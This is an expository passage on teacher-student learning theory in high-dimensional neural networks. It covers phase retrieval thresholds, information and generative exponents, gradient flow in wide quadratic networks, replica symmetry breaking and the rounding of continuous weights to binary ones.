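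For phase retrieval with a single smooth hidden unit, the predicted threshold is about 6.0, which agrees with simulations on up to 4,000 inputs. Efficient spectral methods achieve some overlap with the teacher from 0.5. These methods use a matrix much like the Hessian, but its weighting of the examples can be optimized. In gradient descent, the loss and the student's current outputs fix that weighting. Starting gradient descent from the best spectral estimate instead of a random point reduced the number of examples needed about fivefold.

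The same mechanism can produce grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises. In a run with 5,000 inputs and 17.5 examples per input, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value. Later the student aligned with the teacher, and the gap between the two losses closed. The delay grows as the number of examples falls towards the threshold, because the negative curvature weakens.

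Extra hidden units in the student can make the starting point more informative. In *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025) studied networks whose hidden units square their responses. In all but a few cases, widening the student lowered the number of examples needed for the initial Hessian to point towards the teacher. For a one-unit teacher, this number falls to 0.5 per input coordinate as the student becomes very wide, the lowest known for efficient methods. In effect, the many random hidden units average out the noise that a single student's outputs add to the Hessian.

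### Information and generative exponents

The sign function reveals the teacher through the slope of the loss, and h² reveals it through the curvature. Some outputs hide it more deeply. To measure this, write the label as f(z), where z is the teacher's response, and expand f in Hermite polynomials:

He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, …

The Hermite polynomials He_j(z) are uncorrelated when z is a standard Gaussian variable. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) defines the information exponent p of a function as the smallest j ≥ 1 for which He_j appears in its Hermite expansion. The exponent is 1 for the sign function, 2 for z² and 3 for He₃.

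Online stochastic gradient descent uses each example for one step and then discards it. If p is above 2, it needs about N^(p−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. A rough estimate explains the exponent p−1. Let q be the student's overlap with the teacher and η the step size.

1. Each step raises q by about η·q^(p−1), which is tiny at the start because q is about 1/√N.
2. Each step also adds random noise of length about η√N. Rescaling the weights to their original length then lowers q by about η²N·q/2.
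3. For the gain to exceed the loss at the start, η can be at most of order N^(−p/2).
4. With this step size, q takes about q^(−(p−2))/η steps to grow, which is N^(p−1).

With 1,000 weights and p = 3, that requirement is about a million examples, although a number proportional to N is enough in principle to identify the teacher. The estimate does not use information about how solutions cluster. According to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026), smoothing the loss lowers the requirement to about N^(p/2) examples.

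Transforming the labels can help much more. If y = He₃(z), then y is uncorrelated with z, but E[y³z] = 324, so cubing the labels lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any label transformation can achieve. For polynomial f, it is 2 if f is even and 1 otherwise, so no transformation can make phase retrieval as easy as learning from signs.

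*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) gives an extreme example in which the label is z multiplied by independent Gaussian noise. The average label is zero for every z, so the information exponent is infinite. Squaring the labels makes their average z², which lowers the exponent to 2. The same paper describes a problem that has both exponents equal to 4 and requires about N² examples. The reversed wedge at its critical width, where AMP learns nothing at any fixed density, has a generative exponent of 3. Its labels take only two values, so a transformation can only shift and rescale them.

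Gradient descent can implicitly transform labels if it uses the same examples twice. The first step changes the student's response to an input by an amount that depends on the input's label. The second step multiplies the label by a function of that response, which introduces y² and higher powers. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) argues that the generative exponent, instead of the information exponent, can determine how many examples SGD needs on a two-layer network.

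If the teacher depends on several directions, the student can use the directions it has already recovered to find the next one. *The Generative Leap* (2025) therefore computes an exponent for the remaining directions at each stage. In the example with u and v, u has exponent 1, and v has exponent 2 once the student has recovered u.

### Quadratic networks with many hidden units

Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, let the hidden layers of the student and teacher grow in proportion to the number of inputs, N. Write b for the student's relative width, which is its number of hidden units divided by N, and b* for the teacher's. Each hidden unit squares its response, and the output is the average of these squares with its mean subtracted. It depends on the weight vectors only through the matrix

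Z = average of wᵢwᵢᵀ over the hidden units,

so recovery means finding the teacher's Z. This matrix has a number of unknowns proportional to N², and the number of examples must grow at the same rate.

A student has bN² weights. Rotations that mix its hidden units leave Z unchanged and account for about b²N²/2 degrees of freedom. Dividing the remaining degrees of freedom by N² gives b − b²/2.

Martin and his co-authors first analysed gradient flow with a penalty on the squared weights, and let the penalty tend to zero only after training had finished. For noise-free labels and a teacher with b* = 0.2, their formulas give these thresholds, in examples divided by N²:

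| Student's relative width b | Recovery with a vanishing penalty | Recovery without a penalty (conjectured) | Minimiser becomes unique | Degrees of freedom, b − b²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 0.3 | 0.247 | 0.255 | 0.280 | 0.255 |
| 0.4 | 0.255 | 0.320 | 0.323 | 0.320 |
| 0.6 | 0.256 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.420 |
| 1.0 | 0.256 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.500 |

If the student is as wide as the teacher, all the thresholds coincide. A wider student needs more examples, but with a vanishing penalty the number needed stops rising at a relative width of about 0.44. At that width and above, a student with enough examples recovers the teacher even while other weights still fit every label, because the penalty selects the fit with the smallest total squared weight, which is then the teacher.

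In the binary perceptron, by contrast, the teacher becomes the only solution at a density of 1.245, but AMP doesn't find it until the density reaches 1.49. A unique solution is therefore not enough for known efficient algorithms to recover the teacher there, whereas the quadratic network's teacher can be recovered while other solutions still exist.

Without a penalty, the conjectured threshold is the smaller of the values in the last two columns. For wide students, the minimiser becomes unique before the number of examples reaches the number of degrees of freedom, because Z can't have negative eigenvalues, which rules out many matrices that would otherwise fit the labels. At densities where the minimiser is not unique, the error that unpenalised training reaches can also depend on the size of the initial weights.

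The evidence for these columns varies. The recovery threshold with a penalty comes from a non-rigorous calculation that assumes late training does not depend on its early history. It agrees well with simulations, most of which used 100 inputs. The formula without a penalty is a conjecture based on simulations. For students with b below 1, uniqueness is also partly conjectural, because the calculation describes only the area around the point that training reaches.

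### What training can reach among separated optima

Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, study how low an efficient method can push the training error, and how close it gets to the teacher, when full recovery is not achievable. They fix the number of examples per input coordinate. When this number is above a threshold that depends on the model, the loss has a single best minimum, which is correlated with the teacher and has a bowl-shaped neighbourhood. Suitable algorithms, including AMP, can reach it. With fewer examples, the loss can have many well-separated near-optimal points. This is replica symmetry breaking, the closest counterpart here to clustering.

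Montanari and Zhou designed a two-stage AMP algorithm for both ranges and proved what training and test errors it achieves. They expect no polynomial-time algorithm to achieve a lower training error, because similar algorithms appear to be optimal in related problems. They don't prove this even for Lipschitz algorithms, the class covered by Huang, Sellke and Sun's impossibility theorem for projection pursuit.

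In one test, the teacher used a ReLU and the student used x + √2(x² − 1). Gradient descent came close to the predictions for the two-stage algorithm, but both had a much larger test error than AMP designed for the correct model. A student can therefore minimise the wrong loss as well as an efficient algorithm is expected to and still be far from the best estimate of the teacher.

### Symmetries and rounding to binary weights

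No method can distinguish teachers that give the same labels to every input. In phase retrieval, the student can recover w* only up to its overall sign. If a network adds the outputs of identical hidden units, the student can recover the units but not their order. In a quadratic network, it can't identify the individual units, because any rotation that mixes them gives the same Z. Annesi and his co-authors therefore measured recovery with an overlap that combines all pairs of student and teacher units.

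Suppose the teacher is a single neuron with binary weights, but the student is trained with continuous weights and then rounded to their signs. Gaussian inputs favour no particular axis, and neither does gradient descent from a random start. The student's error is therefore a random direction perpendicular to the teacher. If the overlap is q, each weight, after rescaling, behaves like

q·w*ᵢ + √(1 − q²)·z,

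where z is a standard Gaussian variable. Its sign is correct with probability Φ(q/√(1 − q²)). Rounding raises an overlap of 0.9 to 0.96, but it lowers an overlap of 0.5 to 0.44. It helps only when q is above about 0.77. At an overlap of 0.95, about one sign in 850 is still wrong.

Such a student uses the fact that the teacher is binary only after training, when its weights are rounded to signs. With sign outputs, it can tilt its weight vector slightly without changing any training label, so at any fixed density its overlap with the teacher stays below 1 and a positive fraction of the rounded signs is wrong. AMP uses the binary restriction in every iteration and recovers all the signs above a density of 1.49. In noise-free phase retrieval, a successful continuous student has already found w* or −w*, so rounding removes only numerical error.

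With several quadratic hidden units, rounding too early can give the wrong weights even when the student matches the teacher perfectly. If the teacher has two binary units, w₁* and w₂*, a student that finds (w₁* + w₂*)/√2 and (w₁* − w₂*)/√2 reproduces every label exactly. But the first of these vectors is zero wherever w₁* and w₂* differ, which is about half the positions, so rounding gives those entries arbitrary signs. The rounded vector then agrees with w₁* on only about 75 per cent of its entries. Recovering the teacher requires first finding the rotation that makes every entry +1 or −1, which for two units is a search over a single angle. Even then, the order of the two units and the overall sign of each remain unknown.
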